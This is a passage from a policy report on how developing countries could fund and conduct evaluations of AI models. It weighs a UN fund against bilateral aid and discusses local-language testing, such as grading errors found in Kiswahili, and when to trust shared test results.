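A UN fund could support AI evaluation without setting rules for it. The fund could pay a national laboratory's salaries and let the laboratory choose its own tests, much as the Adaptation Fund pays national institutions directly. This might satisfy India better than a treaty, though donors would probably still want to set some conditions.

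### Where the views conflict

Advocates of institutes and supporters of deployment disagree about whether poorer countries should test frontier models. The World Bank report's abstract, as it appears in Polity's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), describes advancing frontier AI as out of reach for most developing countries in the near term. That description refers to building frontier models, which costs far more than testing them. Even so, if the UK's institute had already tested a model well for biological or cyber dangers, a poor country would gain little by repeating the full test.

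Local tests of the same models can still be worthwhile, because a foreign laboratory could easily miss weaknesses like those that the 2025 joint exercises found in Kiswahili. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions, which also supports some local testing, because someone has to check whether the adapted tools work.

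Whether a country can trust shared results without local control depends on what it can check. Native speakers can catch grading errors like those Kenya's team found in Kiswahili, but finding a faulty software setting requires running the test again. Cai and Guan want countries to recognise each other's testing tools, which would save work, but a tool that is reliable in English can still fail in Telugu. A country would be wise to accept shared results only with the prompts and answers attached, and to rerun a sample of the tests itself.

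The evidence on multilateral and bilateral funding is the weakest. The Oxford comparison has no control group of ordinary bilateral aid programmes. Its closest case is the Just Transition Transaction, in which foreign donors pledged $8.5 billion for South Africa's energy transition. The paper rates it poorly on donor influence, long-term commitment and independent audits. But donors also dominate the much larger Global Fund. One troubled energy deal is also weak evidence of how a small grant for a testing team would work.

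Bilateral funding for AI has arrived sooner than multilateral funding. British and Canadian aid already supports the Cape Town hub, while the UN's proposed fund was still seeking its first contributions in November 2026. A multilateral fund could reach countries that no donor takes a special interest in, and could continue if one government cut its aid budget. But a laboratory that needs to pay engineers next year has a better chance of getting the money from an aid agency or a foundation.
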